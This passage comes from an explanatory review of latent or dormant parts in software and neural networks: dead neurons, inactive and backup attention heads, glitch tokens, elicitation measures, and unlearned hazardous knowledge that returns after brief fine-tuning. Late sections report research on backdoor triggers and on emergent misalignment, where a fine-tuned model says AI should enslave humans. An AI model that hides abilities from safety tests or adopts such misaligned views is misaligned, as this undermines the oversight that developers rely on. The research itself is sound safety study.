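The argument is partly right. Suppose a network's output is a × b, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a. If both start at exactly 0, both gradients are 0 and neither value changes. If both start at 0.01, each gives the other a small gradient, and with a learning rate of 0.1 their product passes 0.9 after about 60 steps. Gradient descent can therefore build parts that are useless alone, but only if they already have some small effect together.

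The task gets much harder as the number of parts grows. With three weights that start at 0.01 and must multiply to 1, the same training takes about 1,000 steps. Weight decay with λ = 0.1 barely slows training with two weights, but it stops training with three. The gradient pushes each of the three weights up by about 0.01², or 0.0001, while the decay pulls it down by 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, so all three shrink toward zero unless they start above about 0.1.

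Gradient descent cannot follow a path where the loss is completely flat, but it can follow a slope far too slight for a test that counts correct answers to detect. Genetic programming has the opposite strengths. Dang and colleagues' search accepted ties, so it could connect an inactive gate through a series of changes that did not affect the score.

Pope mentions direct evidence from neural networks, a study of attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. Some heads in a language model copied a person's name to where the model used it. When the researchers disabled those heads, other heads that did not normally appear to copy the name began doing so.

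## Inactive parts observed in deployed software and released models

Unused parts also occur in deployed software and released AI models, without anyone planting them for a study. They are easier to understand in ordinary software, because its programmers usually know what they were for.

### Old trading code at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its trading system ran code that the company had stopped using in 2003. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated and set out the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

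The old code, Power Peg, belonged to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had traded enough shares to fill the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. This change would have made Power Peg keep trading after an order was filled, but the code never ran.

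In 2012 Knight developed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed one, and nobody checked the work. When orders with the flag set arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

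Power Peg was dormant code containing a complete function, and a new input activated it on a server whose program had not changed. The 2005 fault resembles neutral drift because it broke dormant code without affecting any result. Neither tests of the functions Knight was using nor tests on the seven updated servers could have revealed the fault.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC (2013) order also faulted Knight for lacking controls to keep retired code from running. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

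Most unused code in ordinary software is mundane. A program that needs one function from a library (a collection of ready-made code) often includes the rest of the library too. The extra functions may work perfectly, but the program never calls them, so no test of the program runs them. Many stay unreachable unless a programmer adds a call or an attacker finds a way to make one.

Knight's staff could read Power Peg's code to find out what it did. Nobody wrote the individual parts of a neural network, so researchers have to infer what an inactive part would do.

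### Neurons that hardly respond

The strictest way to count unused neurons is to look for outputs of exactly zero. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) counts a neuron as dead if it output zero throughout a training step, which covered just over a million tokens. The researchers trained their own models with a penalty on neuron activity so that running them would take less computation. At the penalty strength they recommend, more than 30% of neurons were dead. Because the penalty pushes outputs toward zero, this figure is a poor estimate of the share of dead neurons in ordinary models.

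A million tokens is too small a sample to show that a neuron never responds. A neuron that responds to one token in ten million on average has about a 90% chance of not responding to any token in the sample.

Many current models use smoother neurons whose output is rarely exactly zero, so researchers need a cutoff for counting a neuron as dead. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) ran two released models on text and calculated the updates that further training would make, without applying them. They counted a neuron as dead if the squared size of its update was below 1% of the layer's average and its typical activity was below 5% of the layer's median.

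In Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion weights, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons (1.1%) were dead. Most were in the early layers, and after the tenth layer fewer than 0.1% of each layer's neurons were dead. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer were dead. Dewulf and colleagues found no such problem in the model's later layers, which have a different structure.

They trace the dead neurons to Muon, the training method that both models' developers used. Muon adjusts the update to a whole layer's weight matrix at once, but in some layers a neuron with a small gradient still gets a small update. The neuron then contributes little to the output, so its next gradient is small too. They prevented this in their own training runs by forcing every neuron's update to be the same size.

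These dead neurons are probably leftover capacity rather than hidden functions. More than 99% of the neurons that were dead on one dataset were also dead on the others, which included web text, code and mathematics. They are therefore unlikely to specialize in any of those subjects, but they could respond to something that none of the datasets contained. Dewulf and colleagues call their results on released models preliminary.

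The evidence is mixed on whether preventing dead neurons, which may be wasted capacity, improves a model. Dewulf and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion weights and averaged each model's scores on eight benchmarks. The model trained with the plain Muon optimizer scored 56.0%. One trained with a variant that prevents dead neurons scored 55.5%, and one trained with Aurora, which also prevents them but stays closer to Muon's original update, scored 57.2%.

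### Low average activity

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions, often use a looser measure. They call a neuron dormant if its average activity is small compared with the rest of its layer. For neuron i in a layer of H neurons, the score is

sᵢ = mean|hᵢ| / ((1/H) · Σₖ mean|hₖ|)

where hᵢ is the neuron's output and each mean is over a batch of inputs. The neuron is dormant if sᵢ is below a chosen cutoff. Unlike dormant code, a dormant neuron still runs on every input.

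A neuron with low average activity can still respond strongly to rare inputs. Suppose a neuron outputs 20 on one input in a thousand and 0 on the rest, while the average neuron in its layer has a mean activity of 1. Its score is only 0.02, but it may determine the model's output on the inputs that activate it, as some neurons in backdoored models do when the trigger appears.

A dormant neuron may also still be learning. Suppose a neuron outputs h = max(0, wx) and adds vh to a later value y. When wx is positive, the gradient for its incoming weight is

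∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂y · v · x

The output h does not appear in this formula, so a neuron that outputs 0.01 can get as large a gradient as one that outputs 1. Training may soon make the weaker neuron much more active.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, measured activity and gradients in a small network that controlled three drones providing emergency communications. In one layer, about 45% of neurons were dormant at a cutoff of 0.5, but about 17% had gradients below the researchers' gradient cutoff. At least 60% of the dormant neurons therefore had gradients above the gradient cutoff.

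Whether a neuron was dormant also depended on which drone's observations the network was processing. In the layers that chose actions, 5 to 18% of neurons were dormant for at least one drone but not for all three. The layers had only 32 neurons each, so these percentages can't be generalized to large language models, but they show that low average activity is weak evidence that a neuron is useless.

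### Attention heads that switch off

For each token in a text, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones. It then outputs a weighted average of vectors, called values, computed from those tokens. The weights must add up to 1, so a head cannot give every token a weight of zero. It can still produce an output close to zero by putting almost all the weight on a token whose value is close to zero. Such a token, usually the first in the text, is called an attention sink.

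If an attention head puts 98% of its weight on a sink whose value vector is zero, and every other value vector has length 1, the head's output has length at most 0.02. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) trained a single head to output zero for some tokens and reproduce the input for others. The head developed a sink with a value near zero and used it only for the tokens where it had to output zero.

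Other evidence suggests that sinks work as an off switch. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, on a task where a head must act only when a trigger appears, any one-layer softmax model whose error approaches zero must put nearly all its attention on a sink when the trigger is absent. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that giving each head a separate gate that depended on the input made sinks unnecessary, but a gate with a fixed setting did not.

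One attention head in Llama 2-7B, a released language model, is active or inactive depending on the input. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* describes a 2024 study which found that the head spread its attention over many tokens in computer code but was inactive on Wikipedia text, where it put almost all its attention on the first token. Removing the head when it was inactive made no difference to the model's loss. A tester who used only Wikipedia text would therefore conclude that the head did nothing, although it has a function on code.

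In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025), Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues measured how common inactive heads are in 14 released models. For each input, they set the outputs of apparently inactive heads to zero and checked whether accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within 1% of the original. They compared several ways of identifying these heads. The table shows the largest share of heads they could zero out within that limit using two methods: looking for attention sinks on the first token, and the best of their other measures.

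| Model | First-token attention | Best other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The most reliable measure of inactivity was usually the size of a head's output compared with other heads in its layer. Measuring attention to the first token missed many inactive heads, because a head can spread its attention over several tokens with small value vectors. It can also wrongly flag active heads as inactive, since a head may put much of its attention on the first token and still have a substantial output.

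The 12% average does not mean that developers could permanently delete 12% of the heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose which heads to zero separately for each input, so a head they zeroed on one question might be essential on another. Deleting heads could also remove an ability without lowering the MMLU score, if the questions don't require that ability.

Across several types of fine-tuning, each model's distribution of head scores stayed close to that of its base model. The inactive heads were not necessarily the same ones before and after, but the result gives no sign that fine-tuning activates many inactive heads.

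### Backup heads

Some attention heads contribute little until researchers disable other heads, and then take over some of the disabled heads' work. Pope's example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model picks a name to finish a sentence. If the sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave a drink to someone, the missing name should be "Mary". The model favored the correct name 99.3% of the time, largely because three "name mover" heads copied that name to the end of the sentence.

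Wang and colleagues disabled the name mover heads by replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The averages kept general information about the sentence but not which name to copy. Other heads then began to copy the correct name, and the researchers called them backup name movers.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backups compensate. In the intact model, the correct name scored 2.57 higher than the other name, which made it about 13 times as likely. Removing the three name movers reduced this margin only to 2.29, or about 10 times as likely, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their usual outputs after removing the name movers, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

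Someone who removed only the name movers would therefore conclude that they account for about a tenth of the margin, which understates their role. A main part and its backup can both look useless when each is removed alone. Suppose a program outputs a + b, where a is normally 1 and b is max(0, 1 − 2a). Normally b is 0, so the output is 1. Setting a to 0 raises b to 1, and the output is still 1. Setting only b to 0 also leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 brings it down to 0.

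Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual parts in an intact model may not distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a useless part. Both can have the same output and gradient, and removing either can have no effect. They instead measure how much each head's importance grows after the main heads are removed. Given one known backup and one other head, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. But the researcher must already know which heads are the main ones.

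Similar compensation occurs in larger models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion weights. They measured how strongly each layer's output directly supported the model's top answer, and how much that answer's score fell when they replaced the layer's output with one from another prompt. They expected the score to fall by at least as much as the layer's direct support, because later layers also use its output. In most cases it fell by less.

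This model's developers had not used dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Dropout would have been an obvious reason for the network to develop backups, so something else must be responsible. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation in several families of models on ordinary text, but it was partial and varied a lot between prompts. Fine-tuning may strengthen compensation. In an initial experiment in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), compensation for one of GPT-2's name movers grew as researchers fine-tuned the model on the name task.

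### Whether backups are really dormant

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups are already active in the intact model. They studied how four language models judge statements to be true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect that separated true statements from false ones. The researchers varied the strength of these neurons' signal and measured how much later parts of the network contributed to the correct answer. The results were close to a straight line:

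contribution = b + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the main signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed, and b and γ are constants for each part. If b is 1 and γ is −3, the part lowers the correct answer's score by 2 in the intact model and raises it by 1 when the main signal is gone. The part follows the same rule in both cases, even though it looks like a backup that has switched on.

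Of the 81 parts that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative, as in the example. The lines Ahmad and colleagues fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. On GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, all with negative slopes.

This probably explains many apparent backups, but three of the ten GPT-2 heads did not fit the explanation, so some may still switch on in a different way. Gong and colleagues' figures also suggest that the backups are not completely dormant, since they already contributed 0.57 before the researchers removed anything.

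On either account, the backup name movers contain an organized function, because they copy the correct name. They run on every input, but this ability is largely hidden while the main heads are working. The experiments activated it by modifying the model, but if Ahmad and colleagues are right, an ordinary input that weakens the main signal should have a similar effect.

### Under-trained tokens

Before training a language model, developers build its vocabulary from character sequences that are common in a sample of text. If a sequence is common in that sample but rare in the training data, its token gets hardly any training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) uses the term "glitch tokens" for the undertrained tokens that cause problems. When one appears in a prompt, the model may produce erratic or incoherent text, or text that breaks its developer's rules. An early large study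 from 2024 examined 182,517 tokens in seven models.

*From Where Words Come* (2026) analyzes under-trained tokens in three code-writing models. In StarCoder2, 44% of these tokens came from variable names or parts of them. Names can appear so often in one large software project that they get their own tokens, even if they hardly occur anywhere else. In CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, which have larger vocabularies, most under-trained tokens were words or characters from non-Latin scripts.

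Researchers can find under-trained tokens without waiting for strange output. *MUTANT* (2025) added dummy tokens that never occurred in the training data and averaged their weights. Real tokens with weights close to this average were likely to be under-trained. Weight decay may have shrunk the weights of these tokens almost to zero, or the weights may still be close to their random starting values.

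Input can also activate under-trained tokens, because anyone can type one into an unchanged model. But their weights are leftover capacity with no organized function. The model probably responds oddly to them because its later layers receive a vector unlike those they handled in training. *GlitchPatch* (2026) repairs glitch tokens by splitting the affected text into different tokens, without changing the model's weights. This suggests that the rest of the network can handle the same text when it is split this way.

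Ordinary tests rarely include such tokens. A vocabulary usually has no more than a few hundred thousand entries, so a tester can try every token separately, but not every combination of tokens.

### Changes that are harmless only in some contexts

Much of the evidence about attention heads comes from experiments that change values inside a network. These changes can activate parts that no natural input would. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a small network that sorts inputs into classes A, B and C.

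Their intervention takes an input from class B and adds the average difference between A inputs and B inputs to the network's internal values. The aim is to make the network output A, and it does. But in one of their two cases, this happens only because the intervention activates a neuron that outputs 0 on every natural input. The neuron also adds to the score for C, so the final scores are:

- A: 0.25
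- B: 0.25
- C: v − 0.5

Here v depends on the context, and A wins ties with B. If v is 0, the network outputs A, and the intervention appears to have worked. If v is 0.9, C scores 0.4 and wins. Without the intervention, C would score only −0.1 in that context, and the network would correctly output B.

Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioral change, meaning an intervention that seems harmless in some contexts but changes behavior in others. They built the network to show that such changes are possible and did not observe one in a released model. However, they found that three common kinds of intervention pushed networks' internal values away from those that natural inputs produce, which could activate hidden parts.

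The same problem could affect experiments that remove heads. Zeroing a head might leave MMLU accuracy unchanged but alter the model's behavior on code, as the Llama 2-7B example suggests. The problem also matters to developers who edit a model's internal values to correct its behavior, because an edit that passes tests in some contexts may cause errors in others.

Grant and colleagues point out that finding every dormant behavioral change would require testing all possible contexts, which is not feasible. They recommend that researchers report how far an intervention moves a network's internal values from their natural range, and test the intervention in varied contexts.

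## Experiments that bring out abilities tests had missed

Researchers have often given a model a new prompt or a little fine-tuning and seen its score jump on a test it had failed. They then have to work out whether the change brought out an existing ability or taught a new one.

Researchers can say that a change to a model revealed a latent ability, rather than taught a new one, only if they limit the size of the change. Without a limit, a developer could overwrite all of a model's weights with those of a better model, and every model would "contain" every ability. Setting the limit requires a measure of how much a change could teach. The number of training examples is a poor measure, because a thousand near-copies of one example can teach less than ten varied examples.

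### Counting the information that training supplies

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure the useful information a model takes from its training data. They start from the loss on a single example, which is −log₂ p if the model gives the correct answer probability p. The loss is 1 bit at a probability of 1/2 and 2 bits at 1/4.

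The loss is also the length of a message. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model, and only Alice knows the correct answers to a list of questions. She sends Bob each answer in a code based on the model's predictions, which takes few bits if the model already expected that answer. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, though she has sent him only the answers.

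Some of those bits did not teach the model anything general, because even the final model can't predict new answers perfectly. Donoway and colleagues subtract that part, which gives the excess description length (EDL):

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on new examples. Training can go through the data several times, but only the first pass counts toward the sum.

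Suppose two models each train on eight questions, each with four possible answers. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits, and both end with a test loss of 0.1 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 93% on the correct answer.

| Model | Loss on each question in the first pass | Sum | 8 × final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 bits |
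| B | 2, 2, 1.9, 1.8, 1.5, 1.1, 0.7, 0.4 | 11.4 | 0.8 | 10.6 bits |

Tests before and after training would give the same results for both models. But A took only 2.3 bits from the data, while B took more than four times as much. It is as if training only had to select which of A's existing abilities to use on the questions.

### Elicitation and teaching

Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. Suppose each model had trained on only the first two questions, leaving A with a test loss of 0.1 bits and B with 1.9. A's EDL per example would be (2.5 − 0.2)/2 = 1.15 bits, and B's would be (4 − 3.8)/2 = 0.1 bits. With all eight questions, A's figure falls to 0.29 bits and B's rises to 1.3. They take a steady fall as a sign of elicitation and an initial rise as a sign of teaching.

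The rise occurs because a new skill often has several parts, and the first examples help little until the model has seen most of those parts. If a skill has ten equally common parts and each example shows one at random, the model needs about 29 examples on average to see all ten.

In experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with models of 1 to 14 billion weights, Donoway and colleagues saw both the teaching pattern and the elicitation pattern. When they randomly shuffled the answers, EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should when there is nothing general to learn. They also taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, before training them on a related task. This preparation changed the related task from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern, and the task took roughly 10 to 100 times less information. This result is the best support for the measure, because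 the researchers had put the ability there themselves.

*Bits That Count* reports similar results for reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out a large part of a model's best performance.

A low EDL can mean that the model already had the ability, or just that the ability is simple to learn. For example, a model can learn to answer "B" to every question from a handful of examples, even if it has never done so before. Low EDL is much better evidence of an existing ability when the skill is complicated. If a skill would take thousands of bits to describe and training supplied only fifty, most of the skill must already have been in the model.

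Learning a format can also look like elicitation. A model that starts writing "The answer is 12" instead of "12" improves its loss quickly without getting better at arithmetic, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. EDL is also an average over all inputs, so it could almost miss an ability that matters only on rare ones. If training saves 1 bit on one input in a thousand, that saving adds only 0.001 bits per example.

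### Training a handful of weights

Another way to limit what training can teach a model is to train very few of its weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* did this with randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 of them closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

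At 16 bits each, 100 weights can store at most 1,600 bits, or 200 characters of plain text. That is too little to hold a method for solving science questions, so most of what the model needed must have been in the other weights.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers (26 bytes) that adjusted a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion weights. The model then scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Training it to imitate written solutions took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score. A likely reason is that imitation also requires the model to learn the wording of the solutions, while the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

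Donoway and colleagues found that training a small set of weights falls behind full fine-tuning once the weights have to hold too much information. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight for elicited abilities and more than 1 bit for taught ones. They have no theory that explains these limits.

### Random changes to pretrained weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, replaced training with guessing. They added a small random number to every weight of a pretrained model and checked whether the model got better at a task. Their measure, solution density, is the probability that a random change improves the score by at least m:

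δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

Here θ is the list of weights, s is the score, and ε is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and, in these measurements, standard deviation 0.001.

Density, the share of randomly changed models that match or beat the original, rose with model size. One experiment compared several Qwen2.5 models with 500 randomly changed versions of each. On the math benchmark GSM8K, none of the changed versions matched or beat the original for the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion weights, but 64% did for the largest, which has 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

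These percentages partly measure how well a model tolerates noise. Gan and Isola's density measurements used answers generated with some randomness, so a change with no effect would match or beat the original about half the time. A large model barely affected by the noise would have a density around 50%, while a small model damaged by it would have a density near zero. But the density of changes that improved performance by 5 points or more also rose with model size, which noise tolerance alone explains less well.

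A change that helped on one task often hurt on others. Gan and Isola conclude that large pretrained models are surrounded by a "thicket" of nearby specialists. To use these specialists, they made 5,000 changed copies of a model, scored each on 200 training examples, and had the best 50 vote on each test question. The table compares this method, RandOpt, with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with equal training compute.

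| Task | Original model | PPO | GRPO | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 64.8% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 85.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.4% | 87.0% | 89.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 60.6% | 63.1% | 63.5% | 73.7% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 65.9% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 75.1% |
| USPTO (types of chemical reaction) | 27.2% | 40.2% | 51.0% | 43.0% |

The comparison favors RandOpt because it answers each question 50 times, while the PPO and GRPO models answer once. When Gan and Isola applied voting to those models too, the models' Countdown accuracy rose to about 79%.

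Some of the gain also came from better formatting. On GSM8K with a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, 19.0% of the test questions became correct only because the answer was now in the required format. Another 12.3% were questions the original model had answered wrongly. In the main experiments, the same model scored 79.8% on GSM8K before any changes. Morris and colleagues reached 91% with a larger Qwen2.5 model, which could therefore probably answer much of that share correctly before training.

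A smaller experiment by Gan and Isola suggests where such specialists come from. They trained a small network to continue simple curves, including straight lines, waves and sawtooths. Some small random changes to the trained network made it much better at continuing a straight line. Random changes to a network without pretraining produced no such specialists. A network pretrained only on straight lines was already so good at continuing them that random changes could not improve it. Random changes helped most when the network had learned several kinds of curve and had to continue one of them.

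### Comparison with neutral neighborhoods

In genetic programming, a program's neutral neighborhood is the set of programs that can be reached from it by one neutral change, meaning a change that doesn't affect fitness. Drifting through these neighborhoods helped searches in Cartesian genetic programming by changing which programs the next mutation could produce.

The pretraining loss averages over a huge range of tasks, so small changes to a pretrained model's weights can leave the loss almost unchanged while raising or lowering scores on individual tasks a lot. Gan and Isola compare pretraining to the Baldwin effect, an idea from biology in which evolution tends toward animals that can adapt quickly by learning.

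But the hidden material differs, because inactive nodes have no effect until a mutation connects them, whereas a random change to every weight alters the model's outputs at once. Useful changes are also far more common here than they were late in Langdon's long runs.

### Frozen weights and random biases

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced large gains from random weight changes but found a simpler way to get them. They first changed only one layer of the model, which recovered much of the gain, and then stopped changing the weights altogether.

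A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest score comes next. Dufour and colleagues drew a random number for each token and added it to that token's score at every step. Adding 2 to a token's score, for example, multiplies its probability relative to a token whose number is 0 by e², or about 7.4. Each set of random numbers defined one "member", and the set stayed the same for every question. They then selected the best 50 of 5,000 members and took a vote among their answers, as in RandOpt.

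Across four models and seven tasks, the two methods showed no statistically significant difference in 22 of the 28 combinations. The biases and the weight changes each did better in three of the remaining six. The table shows some of the results, along with those for ordinary voting, in which the unchanged model answers 50 times with some randomness and no selection of members.

| Model and task | Original | Random weight changes | Random output biases | Ordinary voting |
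|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GSM8K | 60.4% | 77.9% | 80.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Countdown | 12.5% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, USPTO | 6.3% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 2.5% |

Voting alone accounts for most of the stronger model's gain. The weaker model also benefited from selection on Countdown, because too few of its unselected answers were correct for voting to work.

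The last row shows that a higher score does not necessarily reveal a hidden ability. Both methods raised accuracy on the chemistry task by more than 25 points, but 31.9% is exactly the score from always answering with the most common reaction type. Selection had found members that favored one answer, and nothing in the result suggests that they knew more chemistry.

Dufour and colleagues also looked for individual specialists. On Countdown, the best single member beat the original OLMo model by 11 points on the 200 examples used to select it, but by only 2.4 points on new ones, because picking the best of thousands on so few examples mostly selects for luck. On new examples, the selected members averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen members 69.4%, and the original 67.7%.

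The large gains still hold after this reply, but they are no longer good evidence for a thicket of experts. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out a thicket, and they tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola measured density up to 32 billion. The case for latent ability on the math tasks is, if anything, stronger. A model with frozen weights cannot have learned anything, so it must already have been able to produce the correct answers that a test missed by taking only its single most likely answer.

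### Rewards that carry no information

The next experiments used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers a question several times and each answer receives a reward. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If the rewards are random, these adjustments should roughly cancel out.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Shao and colleagues that training with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

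Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they cannot have taught the model any mathematics. This strongly suggests that whatever raised the score was already in the model, though it could have been either skill or memorized answers.

There is good evidence of memorization. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found only a marginal improvement on another benchmark, LiveMathBench, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

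Prompt format can also affect how much ability a test detects. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse when prompts used the official chat template. Much of the apparent gain from further training only restored the accuracy the model had without the template before that training.

The best argument that training created something is that the effects of random rewards do not cancel out perfectly. Training software usually stops moving a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20%. This limit is called clipping. A token with a probability of 10% can rise only to 12% or fall to 8%. A token at 90% can fall only to 72%, but its upper limit would be 108%, so clipping never stops it from rising. Clipping therefore favors whatever the model already does most. Shao and colleagues argued that in Qwen this bias strengthened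 a habit of reasoning in computer code.

On that account, training made the habit more reliable but did not create it. Another group disputes even this, arguing that the bias is too small to matter and that the gains also appear in strong models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how widely a model spreads its choices. It also points out that the studies are hard to compare, since one capped answers at 1,024 tokens and used a fifth of Shao and colleagues' learning rate.

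*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the math questions with random tokens and trained an OLMo-2 model on them with random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a math problem. Neither version contained a problem to solve, so the instruction must have made the difference, probably by prompting the model to behave as it normally does on math. Random updates could then strengthen that behavior. In a related explanation, Gan and Isola suggest that when most random changes to a model help, even a meaningless update has a good chance of helping.

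### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as facts that would help someone make a biological weapon. Developers often check it with a behavioral test, which a model passes if it does no better than guessing on questions about the topic.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied models treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activations when a dangerous topic comes up. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge, which those examples could not have taught.

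When researchers retrain a model on the forgotten topic itself, it is harder to tell whether they are restoring knowledge or teaching it again. To distinguish the two, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, divided the facts to be forgotten into two sets, chosen so that knowing one would not help in guessing the other. After unlearning, they retrained the model on the first set and tested it on the second. Its accuracy returned to 88% of the level before unlearning.

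This is some of the clearest evidence that an ability can remain in a model that fails every test of it. The model could not have worked out the second set from the first, so the facts must have stayed in its weights. Unlearning probably kept them from affecting the output, much as the 0 in (MULT 0 (ADD X X)) keeps a working addition from affecting the result.

Relearning is a more plausible explanation when the retraining data cover the same facts as the test, or when the model never had the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data. Their models resisted relearning the missing knowledge from up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The models and attacks differ too much for an exact comparison with Łucki and colleagues' ten examples, but the difference in the amount of data is in the direction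 that Donoway and colleagues' account predicts.

### Bad behavior after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also bring out behavior nobody was looking for. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

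Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the examples requested it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not responsible. The model seems to have learned from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found signs that a model could already produce misaligned answers before the fine-tuning that brought them out. They compared the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning that made it misaligned. One feature that became more active also responded to text by or about morally dubious characters in the pretraining data. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. Fine-tuning on a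 few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior. When a model fine-tuned on insecure code talks about enslaving people, that content must have come from pretraining, because the code examples contain nothing about it.

But a model needs to represent villains in order to write fiction or discuss history, and the original model could do that without acting like one. On this view, the model could already write villainous answers, and fine-tuning made it tend to give them when speaking as the assistant. The experiments support both claims. A safety test of the original model could have been right about its behavior without showing how little fine-tuning was needed to change it.

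## Experiments that plant a hidden behavior in a model

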